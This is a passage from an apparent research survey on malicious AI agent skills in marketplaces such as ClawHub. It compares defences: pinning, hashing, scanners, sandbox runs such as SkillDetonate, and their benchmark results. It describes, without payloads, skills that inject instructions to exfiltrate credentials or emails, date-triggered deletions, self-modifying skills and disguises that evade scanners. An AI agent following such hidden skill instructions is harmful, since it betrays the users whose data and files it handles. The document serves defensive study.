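| 10 March | The author publishes version 1.1 | Keeps 1.0 | Stops 1.1 until someone approves it | Stops the agent from installing 1.1 over 1.0 | Examines 1.1 at the next scan |
| 20 March | The charting package has a new release | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
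| 2 April | The linked page changes | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 15 April | A run edits the notes file | No effect | Detects the edit at the next run | Prevents the edit | Detects it only by scanning the user's copy |
| 1 May | The date condition becomes true | No effect | No effect | No effect | Examines the same files as on 1 March |

Version pinning can also cover the charting package and its dependencies, but not a page or service that someone else controls, because the owner decides what the address returns. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 remote servers at intervals over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave changed responses, although every server still reported its original version number. Such changes may be harmless, but a version check would not detect them. The Hacker News includes pinning in the advice it draws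 from AIR's test, but pinning would not have stopped that test because the change was on the web page. In the Paperclip case, pinning would have protected people who installed before 11 July but kept the malicious version in place for those who installed later.

The main drawback of pinning is that users miss updates. Many already miss them without having chosen to, because they install a skill by copying it. Gao and colleagues identified 1,295 copied skills that their users had never changed, and 40.2% of these lacked at least one update made to the original. Some missed updates matter for safety. In a sample of revised skills that developers had written for their own projects, 27.8% of the revisions changed strict rules, mostly by adding prohibitions, and 24.3% adapted the skill to renamed files or replaced tools.

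Automatic checks find only some of the outdated parts of a frozen skill. In a test with Qwen3.6-Plus, the maintenance tool in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* detected every changed web address and version number, but only 60–67% of configuration changes, data format changes and retired functions.

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact bytes, so in practice any edit produces a different value. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026), a paper on publishing datasets, describes recording the hash of the content that passed the check, computing it again just before use, and refusing to continue if the two differ. The approval then applies to the content, not to a file name or location. For a skill, the hash could also cover downloaded packages and a saved copy of a web page, provided the agent uses that copy instead of the live page.

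*ToolContractGate* computes its hashes at start-up, so it misses any edit made before the next restart. Checking before every call would shorten that interval but take more time, and the system would still have to ensure that the content doesn't change between the check and execution. Hash checks also flag harmless edits. Gao and colleagues found that users had modified 47.4% of copied skills after adopting them, and each of those edits would have required a new approval. If approval is tedious, people will probably start approving edits without reading them.

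The most direct defense against self-modifying skills is to install them read-only. In Metere's proposed design, a skill cannot change once an agent has loaded it. A person must decide on any attempted edit, and the system logs the hashes from before and after. An approved edit produces a new skill that must pass verification before the next session. Something outside the agent's control has to enforce the rule, since an agent that runs as the folder's owner could make it writable again. The drawback is that skills that legitimately keep notes or improve with use would have to store that material elsewhere.

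Moving the notes elsewhere weakens the protection, because an agent may read and follow text from outside the skill's folder. A hash of that folder would also miss lasting instructions that a skill writes into AGENTS.md, a configuration file that agents read. SafeDep lists this as a separate threat. Skills and agent configuration also change together in ordinary development. *Agent Skill Evolution* found that 29% of commits that revised a skill also changed an agent configuration file, compared with 10% of other commits in the same repositories. Among commits of similar size, the figures were 23.0% and 18.5%.

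Rescanning lets users keep receiving updates, but it leaves them exposed until the next scan. A weekly rescan of the Paperclip skills could have cut the 22 days to seven at most, if the scanner had flagged the change. To catch a new package release or an edited web page, the scanner would also have to fetch that content, and it might receive a different version from the one the user's agent gets.

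Scanners are also inconsistent. When Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 of their scans, the verdict matched the original in 84% of cases, and two listings went from benign to flagged. A different verdict is therefore weak evidence that the skill has changed. Comparing file hashes first would show whether it has. If the files are identical, the different verdict comes from the scanner or its rules.

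### When the trigger was there from the start

None of the four remedies stops the deletions on 1 May. The user still has version 1.0, the hash matches, nothing has written to the folder, and a rescan examines the same text that the reviewer approved on 1 March. A better scanner might notice the condition, but it could have done so on the first day.

These remedies keep a skill's content fixed or detect changes to it. They do not control the date, the user's request, the files on the machine or the model, any of which can trigger a condition already in the bundle. Even a self-modifying skill often has this problem in part, because its published files may contain the code that later edits it. In the two-session cases from Ning and colleagues, scanners could inspect that code from the start, but detection rates ranged from 5.2% to 68.8% depending on the scanner and its model.

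## Why reading a skill cannot rule out conditional harm

If a harmful condition is already in the bundle, one might expect a careful enough reader to find it. Readers often do, but a reader who finds nothing hasn't shown that the skill is safe. The argument for this rests on three premises:

1. What a skill does depends on inputs outside the bundle, such as the user's files and the date.
2. The same text can serve a harmless purpose in one skill and a harmful one in another.
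3. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing.

If these premises hold, a person or a scanner can read every file correctly, find nothing wrong and still pass a skill that later does harm. But there are serious objections to each premise, and they suggest that finding nothing wrong is stronger evidence of safety than the argument implies.

### Inputs outside the bundle

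The file organiser's rule for .json files is dangerous only if the user's folder contains credentials, which a reader of the bundle can't know.

However, the reader may not need to know which folder the skill will run in. A sandbox run tests one folder, whereas a reader can consider what the rule would do in any folder and reject the skill on that basis. A reader can also see a date comparison before the date arrives. Reading therefore has an advantage over running the skill, because a reader can see a dormant branch that no test run reaches.

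Pandey and colleagues found a family of listings that included a set-up script that writes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No other file mentioned the script, so the sandbox runs never started it. Reading the listings and running them also flagged mostly different ones. Of the 336 listings that either method rated a threat, reading flagged 303 and running flagged 44, with 11 flagged by both.

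In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used pattern rules and a model to pick 4,287 suspicious skills out of 98,380, then ran them in a sandbox with a 60-second limit. After manual review, they confirmed 157 as malicious. Two researchers then read a tenth of the other 4,130 and concluded that 93.2% of this sample contained conditional code that the sandbox had not triggered.

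Taken at face value, that would mean about 3,850 dormant malicious skills, roughly 25 times the confirmed number. This seems too high, because Liu and colleagues call these skills both "dormant malware" and "potential threats", and useful programs also contain many conditions that don't hold in a given minute. The result shows that readers can find conditional code that a short run misses, but not how much of that code is harmful.

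Reading a skill can reveal conditional harm only if the condition or the resulting harm appears in the text. Neither may appear if the harm comes from a web page that changes after review, another installed skill, or a model's interpretation of an instruction. Rejecting every skill that might do harm under some input would exclude much of the marketplace, since most of the listings that Pandey and colleagues examined can run commands, read files or do something similar.

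### The same text with different purposes

Code that reads an environment variable may be loading an ordinary setting or stealing a key. Liu and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for adding sandbox runs to their static checks. They found that Cisco's rule-based scanner raised false alarms on example commands in documentation, made-up passwords in test files and routine cache-clearing commands, all of which resembled attacks.

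*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) describes a skill that uses the user's existing login token to copy meeting notes to the user's disk. NVIDIA's skillspector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub's overall verdict was clean because the skill openly describes what it does. More generally, skillspector reported possible data exfiltration (sending data out) in 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub judged clean and 3.9% of those it judged suspicious, so this finding hardly separates the two groups.

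A bundle also states its purpose, and checking whether the skill's actions fit that purpose works well for many malicious skills. One email skill in Liu and colleagues' collection told the agent to copy every message to an outside address without telling the user, which no legitimate email tool needs to do. Of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, 73.2% had at least one capability that their documentation didn't disclose.

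An undisclosed capability doesn't prove bad intent. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling a television, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram. Its description didn't make this clear, and ClawHub rated it suspicious, but Koc and colleagues consider it genuine.

The comparison also fails if the stated purpose covers the harmful action. A backup skill has to upload files, and the code that sends them to the user's server may differ from code that sends them to a thief's server only in the address. A reader may be unable to find out who controls that address.

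### What undecidability proves

The premise about general procedures comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

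Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, used similar reasoning in the 1980s to show that no detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Given any detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus". The detector is wrong about this program either way, because the program spreads if the answer is "not a virus" and never spreads if the answer is "virus".

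A similar argument applies to a skill's scripts. For any program Q that only calculates, we can write a script that runs Q and then deletes the user's files. The script deletes the files if and only if Q stops. A checker that could decide for every script whether it ever deletes files would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The best objection is that these theorems apply to a single procedure that must be right about all programs, so they don't make any particular skill undecidable. A reader can trace every path through a ten-line script that renames a file and exits, and many skills have no script. In Koc and colleagues' dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skills, only about one in ten included a code file.

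Real checks can also avoid the theorems by covering only a limited time and a given input. For example, anyone can find out whether a script deletes anything within an hour on a given input by running it for an hour. Testing every input is still impractical, since a single one-kilobyte settings file can have 2^8192 different contents. Another option is to approve only the scripts that a checker can prove harmless. Such a checker would never pass a harmful script, but it would also reject some harmless ones. A registry could reduce the number of harmless scripts rejected by requiring authors to write in a restricted form that is easy to check.

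No such form exists for the instructions in SKILL.md, which matter more in practice. Of the 632 flaws that Liu and colleagues labelled in malicious skills, 84.2% were in these instructions and only 8.5% were in executable code. The meaning of an English instruction depends on the model that reads it, so a proof about the text alone wouldn't establish what the agent does.

The undecidability premise is therefore true but matters the least of the three. It rules out a perfect scanner for all possible skills, which nobody needs. Missing inputs and ambiguous purposes cause more trouble with published skills, and would even if every script's behavior were decidable.

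### How MalSkillBench was built

The argument above does not show how often scanners miss malicious skills in practice. *MalSkillBench* tested nine scanners, some in more than one mode, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The malicious set consists of 703 skills from ClawHub, which two researchers reviewed by hand; 27 from the test suites of existing scanners; and 3,214 generated for the benchmark.

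To generate skills, the team classified attacks by where the harmful content sits (code, instructions or both), what it does, and how the skill's author inserts it. This gave 108 combinations. For each one, a language model stripped of its safety refusals adapted a known piece of malware or prompt-injection text and built it into a skill modelled on a legitimate one.

A coding agent then loaded each candidate in an isolated container and received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring tools recorded network connections, file access and commands. The candidate entered the benchmark if the record matched a sign of the intended attack, such as contact with a particular address, or if a second model reported at least 70% confidence that the attack had occurred. Otherwise the generating model received feedback and tried again, up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates,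 3,214 passed. Two researchers checked 300 of them and agreed with every label.

The team calls these skills "runtime-verified", which is slightly too strong. For attacks made only of instructions, a candidate also passed if the agent noticed the attack and refused, so harm didn't always occur.

The verification also favours attacks that act immediately, which is a larger problem for this question. Each run lasted at most six minutes, so a generated skill that waited for a later date, or for a file that the container lacked, would normally have failed verification and been excluded. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well scanners find immediate attacks. Recall on delayed or context-dependent harm could be lower, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

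The benign skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. The team treated them as benign because they had passed the registry's screening, so a few of the alarms counted as false below may be correct.

### Recall and false alarms

| Scanner | Recall on 3,944 malicious skills | False alarms on 4,000 benign skills | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry (with LLM) | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
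| Cisco (with LLM) | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |

The scanners with high recall use an LLM to judge what a skill is for, and they often mistake ordinary installation steps or requests for access keys for attacks. Snyk and VirusTotal respond to more specific signs, so they raise few false alarms but miss most of the malicious skills. High recall alone doesn't show that a scanner can tell malicious skills from benign ones. One prompt-injection detector that the team tried on skills reached 100% recall by flagging all 7,944 of them, including the benign ones.

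Recall also depends on the kind of attack. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of those in instructions. Sentry, however, found 97.6% of prompt injection attacks, so the detailed results in *MalSkillBench* don't support its abstract's claim that the strongest detector collapses on them.

The choice of test set can reverse the ranking of scanners. On the 703 skills from ClawHub alone, VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, ahead of AI-Infra-Guard at 74.0%. Most of those skills deliver known kinds of malware through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery cases but only 9.1% of the credential-theft cases.

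VirusTotal's four false alarms probably also understate its false-alarm rate. ClawHub uses VirusTotal in its own screening, so the benign set was already missing some of the skills that VirusTotal would flag. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean overall.

### Scanners that flag different skills

Xiong and Zhang's comparison had already found that ClawHub's scanners often contradict each other. Koc and colleagues examined how VirusTotal, ClawHub's rule-based engine and skillspector disagree. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills. In 81.9% of these cases, only one did. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. If their results were independent, all three would be expected to flag about 167, so the overlap is very small but nearly three times the chance level.

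The scanners seem to detect different things. VirusTotal recognises known malware in files, while skillspector examines a skill's instructions and the access it requests. Of the 206 skills with a final ClawHub verdict of malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and skillspector only 6.8%. Of the 25,504 with a suspicious verdict, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and skillspector 75.3%.

Koc and colleagues reasonably conclude that the scanners specialise and that a registry should combine them, although the team works for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which have an interest in a favourable reading. The data can't show which scanner is right, because the final verdict comes from an LLM that sees the scanners' results. But a clean result from all three isn't conclusive. In 50 of the 206 cases the LLM judged malicious, no scanner had flagged the skill, and the LLM relied on other information,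 such as where the skill came from.

### False alarms when malicious skills are rare

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 listings and 50 of them are malicious. At its benchmark rates, Sentry would flag about 49 of the malicious listings and 223 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 18% of its 272 alarms would be correct.

A clean result would be more informative. Sentry would pass about 728 listings, of which roughly one would be malicious, so a pass would lower the probability that a listing is malicious from 5% to about 0.1%. VirusTotal would pass 988, including 39 malicious ones, so a pass would lower the probability only to 4%. A clean result can therefore be strong evidence if the scanner's recall is as high for the skill in question, but nobody has shown that it is for skills with conditional harm.

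The alarms are much less useful if malicious skills are rarer. The next table repeats the calculation with the 0.16% rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed, or 160 malicious skills in a marketplace of 100,000.

| Scanner | 50 malicious in 1,000 | 160 malicious in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry | 49 true and 223 false alarms (18% true) | 157 true and about 23,400 false alarms (0.7% true) |
| Snyk | 14 true and 19 false alarms (42% true) | 46 true and about 2,050 false alarms (2.2% true) |
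| VirusTotal | 11 true and 1 false alarm (92% true) | 35 true and 100 false alarms (26% true) |

Reviewing Sentry's alarms for the larger marketplace at ten minutes each would take nearly 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Reviewing VirusTotal's alarms would take less than 25 hours, but 125 malicious skills would remain undetected.

Liu and colleagues calculated that even if Cisco's rule-based scanner had caught every confirmed malicious skill, those skills would account for at most 1.1% of its alarms. The share of correct alarms could be higher, since some unconfirmed skills may also be malicious.

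### Why prevalence estimates differ

Estimates of how many skills are malicious range from 0.16% to 8.8%:

- Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16%. They required suspicious behaviour in a sandbox and the agreement of two reviewers, and they describe the result as a lower bound.
- *MalSkills* (2026), a paper on a static detector, reports 620 alarms in a collection of about 150,000 skills. Manual review confirmed 400, or roughly 0.27% of the collection.
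- ClawHub's automated verdict was malicious for 206 of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset, or 0.3%.
- *Technical Report* (2026), an early study of ClawHub, lists 76 skills that its team confirmed by hand. *MalSkillBench* gives the number scanned as 3,984, which makes the rate about 1.9%.
- Pandey and colleagues' scanner rated 338 of 6,309 listings malicious or suspicious, or 5.4%.
- Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, used a classifier that labelled 4,397 of 49,943 skills malicious, or 8.8%.

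The figures differ largely because they are based on different evidence. The lowest counts only skills that someone saw misbehave, so it leaves out any whose trigger never occurred in the sandbox. The two highest rely on model judgements that were not confirmed for each skill, so they include false alarms. For example, Wu and colleagues' separate malware detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of benign test skills. At that rate, a registry of 49,943 harmless skills would produce about 1,100 false alarms.

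The studies also define and count malicious skills differently. About a third of the listings with any threat signal in Pandey and colleagues' sample were hacking tools openly published as such, which others might not call malicious. *Technical Report* counts each republished copy of a skill separately, and its team didn't have time to review every alarm. One publisher was responsible for 85 of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills, so a single account can double the measured rate. The studies also sampled different marketplaces at different times, some before and some after a large malicious campaign.

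The low estimates probably understate how common conditional harm is, and the high ones probably overstate how common malice is in general. A marketplace operator would do better to calculate the expected false alarms at several rates than to rely on any one.

### Comparing declared and actual capabilities

Behavioral Integrity Verification, a method that Wu, Li and Liu developed at Palo Alto Networks, is perhaps the strongest case for static inspection. It compares the capabilities that a skill's description and other metadata declare (set D) with those that its code and instructions actually use (set A). This comparison replaces the vague question of whether the skill looks malicious. Both sets draw on the same list of 29 capabilities, such as reading credentials, deleting files and sending data over the network.

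Capabilities in A but not in D are undisclosed, and those in D but not in A are declared but unused. To build each set, the method combines fixed rules with an LLM, which must quote a passage from the skill for every capability it reports. For Python code, the method also traces how data moves, such as from a stored password to a network request.

An LLM judge then receives this evidence and the skill. The final label is malicious if the judge classifies the skill as malicious or the evidence crosses a fixed risk threshold. The threshold matters because a judge can dismiss a correct alarm. In one case, a presentation-editing skill declared only file access, but a line in a 38 KB script gave an outside server control of the machine. Two LLM judges rated the skill safe, but the rules had detected undeclared code execution, which was enough to label it malicious.

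Wu and colleagues tested the method on 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. It reached 92.8% recall (R) and 97.2% precision (P), which gives an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), of 0.949. The same LLM reached an F1 of 0.812 when it simply read each skill once, so most of the gain probably comes from the structured evidence.

This approach partly answers the premise about missing inputs. A capability belongs to A whether or not the code that uses it ever runs. The file organiser's rule for sending .json files would count as undeclared network access even if the user's folder were empty. A branch that waits until a certain date to steal credentials would also count before that date.

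However, the headline score depends heavily on synthetic attacks, which make up 360 of the 404 malicious skills. On the part of the test with the 44 real malicious skills, the method missed 16 of them, and its F1 was only 0.68. That F1 is still better than 0.47 for the LLM alone and 0.26 for a rule-based scanner, but 44 skills are too few for a precise estimate.

A mismatch is also poor evidence of malice by itself. In the ClawHub collection, 80.0% of skills had at least one mismatch, and the classifier attributed 81.1% of those it labelled to causes other than malice, such as poor documentation. The comparison also doesn't detect misuse of a declared capability. If a file-tidying skill declares that it deletes files, the comparison would find nothing wrong if the skill started deleting the wrong ones on 1 January. The data-flow analysis doesn't record where data is sent, so an upload to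 the user's backup service would look the same as an upload to a thief. Scanners also tend to perform worse than they did on a fixed test once malicious authors adapt their skills to them.

### Reading 140 listings in full

Careful manual reading avoids some of these weaknesses. Pandey and colleagues drew 140 listings at random from the 5,971 that their scanner had rated benign, and reviewers read every file in each bundle. They did not see each other's conclusions, and a lead reviewer checked every claimed threat and borderline case against the files.

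They found no missed threat. Two claims seemed plausible, but both failed the second check. One concerned a device fingerprint, which was a random number the skill generated on the user's machine. The other concerned a script that gave itself administrator access, although it already ran with those privileges.

Finding no missed threats in 140 listings is good evidence that the scanner wasn't overlooking large numbers of visibly malicious skills. The 95% upper bound on the share of missed threats is about 2.1%, which still allows for up to about 125 among all 5,971 benign listings, compared with the 338 the scanner flagged. Metano Labs was also reviewing its own scanner.

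The reviewers read the same files as the scanner. They could correct a misreading or notice a dormant branch, but they had no more information than the scanner about the files on a user's disk, the other skills installed there or what a linked page would contain a month later.

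## How a sandbox run exposes hidden behaviour

A sandbox run can create some of the conditions that someone reading a skill's files can only imagine, such as a folder containing credentials. Simply loading the skill and giving the agent a task rarely creates them. Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 listings, mostly once each. Half of the bundles could reach a shell, but the sandbox recorded shell use for only 518 listings, about one in twelve.

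Even that figure may be too high, because an agent also runs commands and reads settings when no skill tells it to. Pandey and colleagues made control runs for a smaller group of listings, and every run included shell use and environment reads. Their main results show environment reads for exactly 518 listings too, so much of this activity probably came from the agent and not from the skills. A useful sandbox therefore has to trigger the hidden behaviour and show that the skill caused it.

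Researchers faced both problems with earlier kinds of add-on. Pandey and colleagues cite Hulk, which tested 48,332 browser extensions in 2014 on web pages that adapted to each extension, and SkillExplorer, which ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Liu and colleagues ran each agent skill three to five times with different inputs. Of the suspicious skills, 762 showed at least one warning sign, but reviewers did not confirm 605 of these as malicious. Most of the 605 were legitimate tools whose normal behaviour resembles an attack, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

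### A test built around the skill

Runtime Skill Audit, which Lan and Xiao built for OpenClaw, looks for the risky parts of a skill and then designs a test to reach them. It works in six steps.

1. An LLM reads the bundle and a static scanner's findings and draws up a profile. The profile lists the tools that the skill may use, such as the shell, the web or the agent's memory. It also covers the skill's apparent purpose, the sensitive files it might touch and the known kinds of attack that would fit it. At this stage there is no verdict.
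2. The system generates tasks from the profile. Each task includes a request that sounds like something a user would want, and not like a security test.
3. The system creates whatever the task needs, such as folders, mock credentials or memories from earlier sessions. For the file organiser described earlier, it would put an auth.json file in the folder.
4. The agent carries out the request in an isolated environment with only that skill enabled. The system records tool calls, file reads and writes, network requests, changes to memory, errors and refusals.
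5. If the run fails before it reaches the relevant part of the skill, a repair model diagnoses the problem. It can add a missing file, allow more time or switch on network access, for example, and then run the task again, up to a fixed limit.
6. An evaluator model reads the trace. It checks whether the agent finished the user's task, whether the run reached the risky part of the skill, and whether any action amounted to misuse.

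The repair step matters because a run that crashes early can look much like a run in which nothing harmful happened. If a skill needs an application that the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, the system supplies a simple imitation that records what the skill tried to do with it.

The evaluator gives one of four verdicts and cites the events in the trace that support it:

- *Benign executed*: the agent completed the task without side effects that matter for security.
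- *Harmful executed*: the trace contains harmful actions.
- *Harmful blocked*: the agent noticed harmful behaviour and refused to carry it out.
- *Uncertain*: the trace is incomplete or doesn't support a confident judgement.

Lan and Xiao illustrate "harmful blocked" with a skill called report-brief-sync, whose stated purpose is to tidy up report notes. If the notes contain certain words, its helper script prepares to send the agent's login file to an outside server. In the test, the agent read the script first, noticed what it did and refused to run it. The trace contained no network request, but the evaluator still labelled the skill harmful.

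That label is correct, but the run did not trigger the hidden behaviour. The agent found the harmful code by reading it, as a good static inspection could have done. Lan and Xiao don't report how many of their detections were "blocked" and how many "executed", so their results don't show how often the prepared conditions triggered an attack.

### The 100-skill test

Lan and Xiao tested the system on 50 malicious skills, which they built from two existing attack benchmarks, and 50 benign skills from OpenClaw's public collection. It detected 44 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of the benign ones. The table compares it with four of the six static methods in the test and omits the other two, which each detected at most one malicious skill.

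| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% | 90% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% | 77% |
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | 75% |
| Semgrep with custom rules | 34% | 0% | 67% |
| SkillScanner with an LLM judge | 98% | 90% | 54% |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 skills that a method classified correctly. For SkillScanner, the best static method, 70% recall and a 12% false-positive rate on equal numbers of malicious and benign skills imply an accuracy of 79%, which is two percentage points above the reported figure. Runtime Skill Audit's advantage is therefore either 13 percentage points, as Lan and Xiao report, or 11.

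The gain in recall is large enough to take seriously, although with only 50 malicious skills, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. False positives differ by only two skills, which could easily be chance.

A bigger concern is that the static methods in this test were weak. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors, and the best was skill-vetter, which has a coding agent read every file without running any code. With the model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. These figures suggest that a good detector that only reads files might have matched Runtime Skill Audit on the 100 skills, but they come from a different set of skills, so they don't prove that reading works better.

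Lan and Xiao also repeatedly revised 20 malicious skills to evade static scanners. After one or two rounds of revision, the two scanners they tested detected none of the skills, while Runtime Skill Audit still detected 19 or 20. But the revisions never targeted Runtime Skill Audit, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would detect skills written to evade it.

Lan and Xiao also ran an ablation, in which they removed the system's stored knowledge to see what it contributed. This knowledge consists of common attack patterns and lessons from an initial batch of ten skills. Without it, the system missed three more skills and raised four more false alarms. Recall fell from 88% to 82%, and the false-positive rate doubled from 8% to 16%. Because the rest of the system stayed in place, the ablation does not show how much the prepared files and the repair step contribute, which are the parts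 that matter most for context-dependent harm.

### Instructions that appear during a run

Runtime Skill Audit uses a language model to judge the trace. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, which applies fixed rules instead. SkillDetonate runs an ordinary agent in a container and records its system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

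A skill can create new instructions while it runs, and an agent may not follow them until a later session. SkillDetonate therefore treats any file that the skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. If the file contains instructions, as a text file in SKILL.md's format would, SkillDetonate feeds them back to the agent in the same session.

This could help with some kinds of delayed activation, such as Ning and colleagues' two-session attacks. SkillDetonate would in principle make the second session's harm occur during the first run, if the skill wrote the new instructions into its own folder. Ji and colleagues did not test it on those cases.

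### Following a marked credential

SkillDetonate also controls what the agent and its programs see when they open a file. Files in the skill's folder open normally. If a program opens a sensitive file on a configured list, such as an SSH key (used to log in to other computers), it receives a unique marker like "#data1" instead of the contents. Any other file outside the skill's folder appears not to exist. The list therefore has to be thorough, because if auth.json were not on it, the file organiser would find nothing to send.

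Take a skill that offers to prepare a support report and tells the agent to include the user's connection details. SkillDetonate would follow the key like this:

1. The agent runs a command that opens the user's private SSH key. SkillDetonate returns "#data1" and notes that this marker stands for a sensitive file.
2. The command's output enters the model's context. The model has never seen the key itself, so if "#data1" appears in anything it writes later, that text must derive from the key file.
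3. The model writes a report that contains "#data1", and SkillDetonate marks the report as sensitive.
4. A second program reads the report and compresses it. The characters "#data1" no longer appear in the result, but the system calls show that the program read a marked file. SkillDetonate marks every file that the program writes from then on.
5. A third program reads the compressed file and sends data to an outside address that is not on the list of trusted destinations. SkillDetonate reports a violation.

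The last step applies the confidentiality rule, under which data from a sensitive file must not reach an untrusted destination. Under a second rule, which protects integrity, an agent that has read the skill may write only to approved folders and must not install or run a program from an untrusted source. This second rule covers attacks that steal nothing, such as overwriting the user's documents.

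Simpler versions of the idea put a fake secret in the sandbox and look for it in outgoing traffic. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the agent gets an ordinary task involving a private code repository and finds a fake SSH key in the usual place. The key contains a value unique to that run, so finding the value in an outgoing request identifies the skill that leaked it. A search for the exact value would miss a key that a program had compressed before sending, but SkillDetonate's record of files and processes would still connect the key to the request.

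Exact matching also works well inside a model's context, as long as the model copies the marker. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) attaches a unique marker to the text that a tool returns and reports no false positives from matching it. If the model rewrites the text and drops the marker, the system must compare wording or meaning instead, which is less certain. SkillDetonate avoids much of this problem by withholding the sensitive text, so the model has nothing to paraphrase.

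### SkillDetonate's results

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious skills from the SkillJect benchmark, each in its original form and two disguised forms, and on 150 benign cases. SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the 450 malicious cases and wrongly flagged 3 of the 150 benign ones (2%). Cisco's scanner without its LLM detected 64% of the original skills but only 31% across the three forms. The same agent detected 62% when simply asked whether a skill was malicious.

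Ji and colleagues then removed each of the two main components in turn:

| Version | Original skills | First disguise | Second disguise | Average | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without marker tracking | 99.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 16.0% |
| Without running new instructions | 98.0% | 96.0% | 30.0% | 74.7% | 0.7% |

Marker tracking hardly affects detection, but without it SkillDetonate produced eight times as many false alarms, because many benign skills read a sensitive file or use the network and only tracking can show whether the sensitive data left the machine. When SkillDetonate did not run new instructions, it missed 70% of the cases that used the second disguise, where the harmful instructions appear only during the run.

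The false-positive rate could be higher on a real marketplace. Benign skills often have to send a credential to the service they work with, and SkillDetonate would flag this unless the service's address were on the trusted list. Pandey and colleagues found that 6.3% of listings combined credential access with network access, so someone would have to keep that list accurate for many services.

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on real malicious skills, starting with the 703 in *MalSkillBench* and keeping the 622 whose harm they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate detected 87.3% on average across the original skills and two disguised forms. On the original skills it detected 87.6%, compared with 98.6% for Cisco's scanner. SkillDetonate's rate stayed above 83% for both disguises, while the scanner's fell to about 10%.

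Ji and colleagues argue that their exclusions make the 87.3% figure a lower bound, but this is uncertain because they excluded 81 skills that their sandbox could not test. If those skills counted as missed, detection of the original forms would fall from 87.6% to about 78%.

The 703 wild skills are also much less varied than their number suggests. Two accounts published 81% of them. Yang and colleagues found 193 distinct skills after removing duplicates, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious on a second review. A score on this collection depends heavily on one common kind of attack, as VirusTotal's results showed.

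SkillDetonate takes 153 seconds per skill on average, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. At that speed, one machine would need about 150 days to test ClawHub's 85,000 skills, but 100 machines could do it in a day and a half. This is manageable for a marketplace that tests each version once, but repeating the test for many requests and environments would multiply the machine time.

### Combining a run with static findings

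*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) measured what running a skill adds to reading its files by giving the same judge different evidence about the same skills. The framework first matches each skill bundle against 58,674 pattern rules. It then runs the skill once, for at most five minutes, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. Finally, a group of Qwen models weighs the evidence and gives a verdict, citing the skill's files or the record of the run.

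In this sandbox, the agent is prompted to treat the skill as untrusted, try only safe steps such as dry runs and tests, and skip any unsafe instruction, recording it and the reason for skipping it. The framework also logs system calls, network traffic and file changes, so it can distinguish what the agent said from what happened.

To score this evidence, the framework gives each suspicious pattern a base score of 40, 70 or 100, depending on its severity, and multiplies it by a factor for the quality of the evidence. The factor is 1.0 if the sandbox recorded the action. It is 0.85 if the agent blocked a dangerous instruction that does appear in the skill's files, and 0.45 for a security-related remark that has no source in them. The scores then combine as follows:

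S = min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × (e₂ + e₃ + …) + b)

Here e₁ is the highest adjusted score, e₂, e₃ and so on are the others, and b is a bonus of up to 15 for independent pieces of evidence. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious. For example, a blocked high-severity instruction scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. If the sandbox also recorded a medium-severity action, which scores 70, the total would be 85 + 7 = 92 before any bonus. Truong-Le and colleagues chose these weights themselves and did not test how other weights would change the results.

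They evaluated the framework on 140 skills that they had not used during development, 80 malicious and 60 benign:

| Evidence given to the judge | Malicious skills found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| Text and static findings | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
| Text and runtime evidence | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

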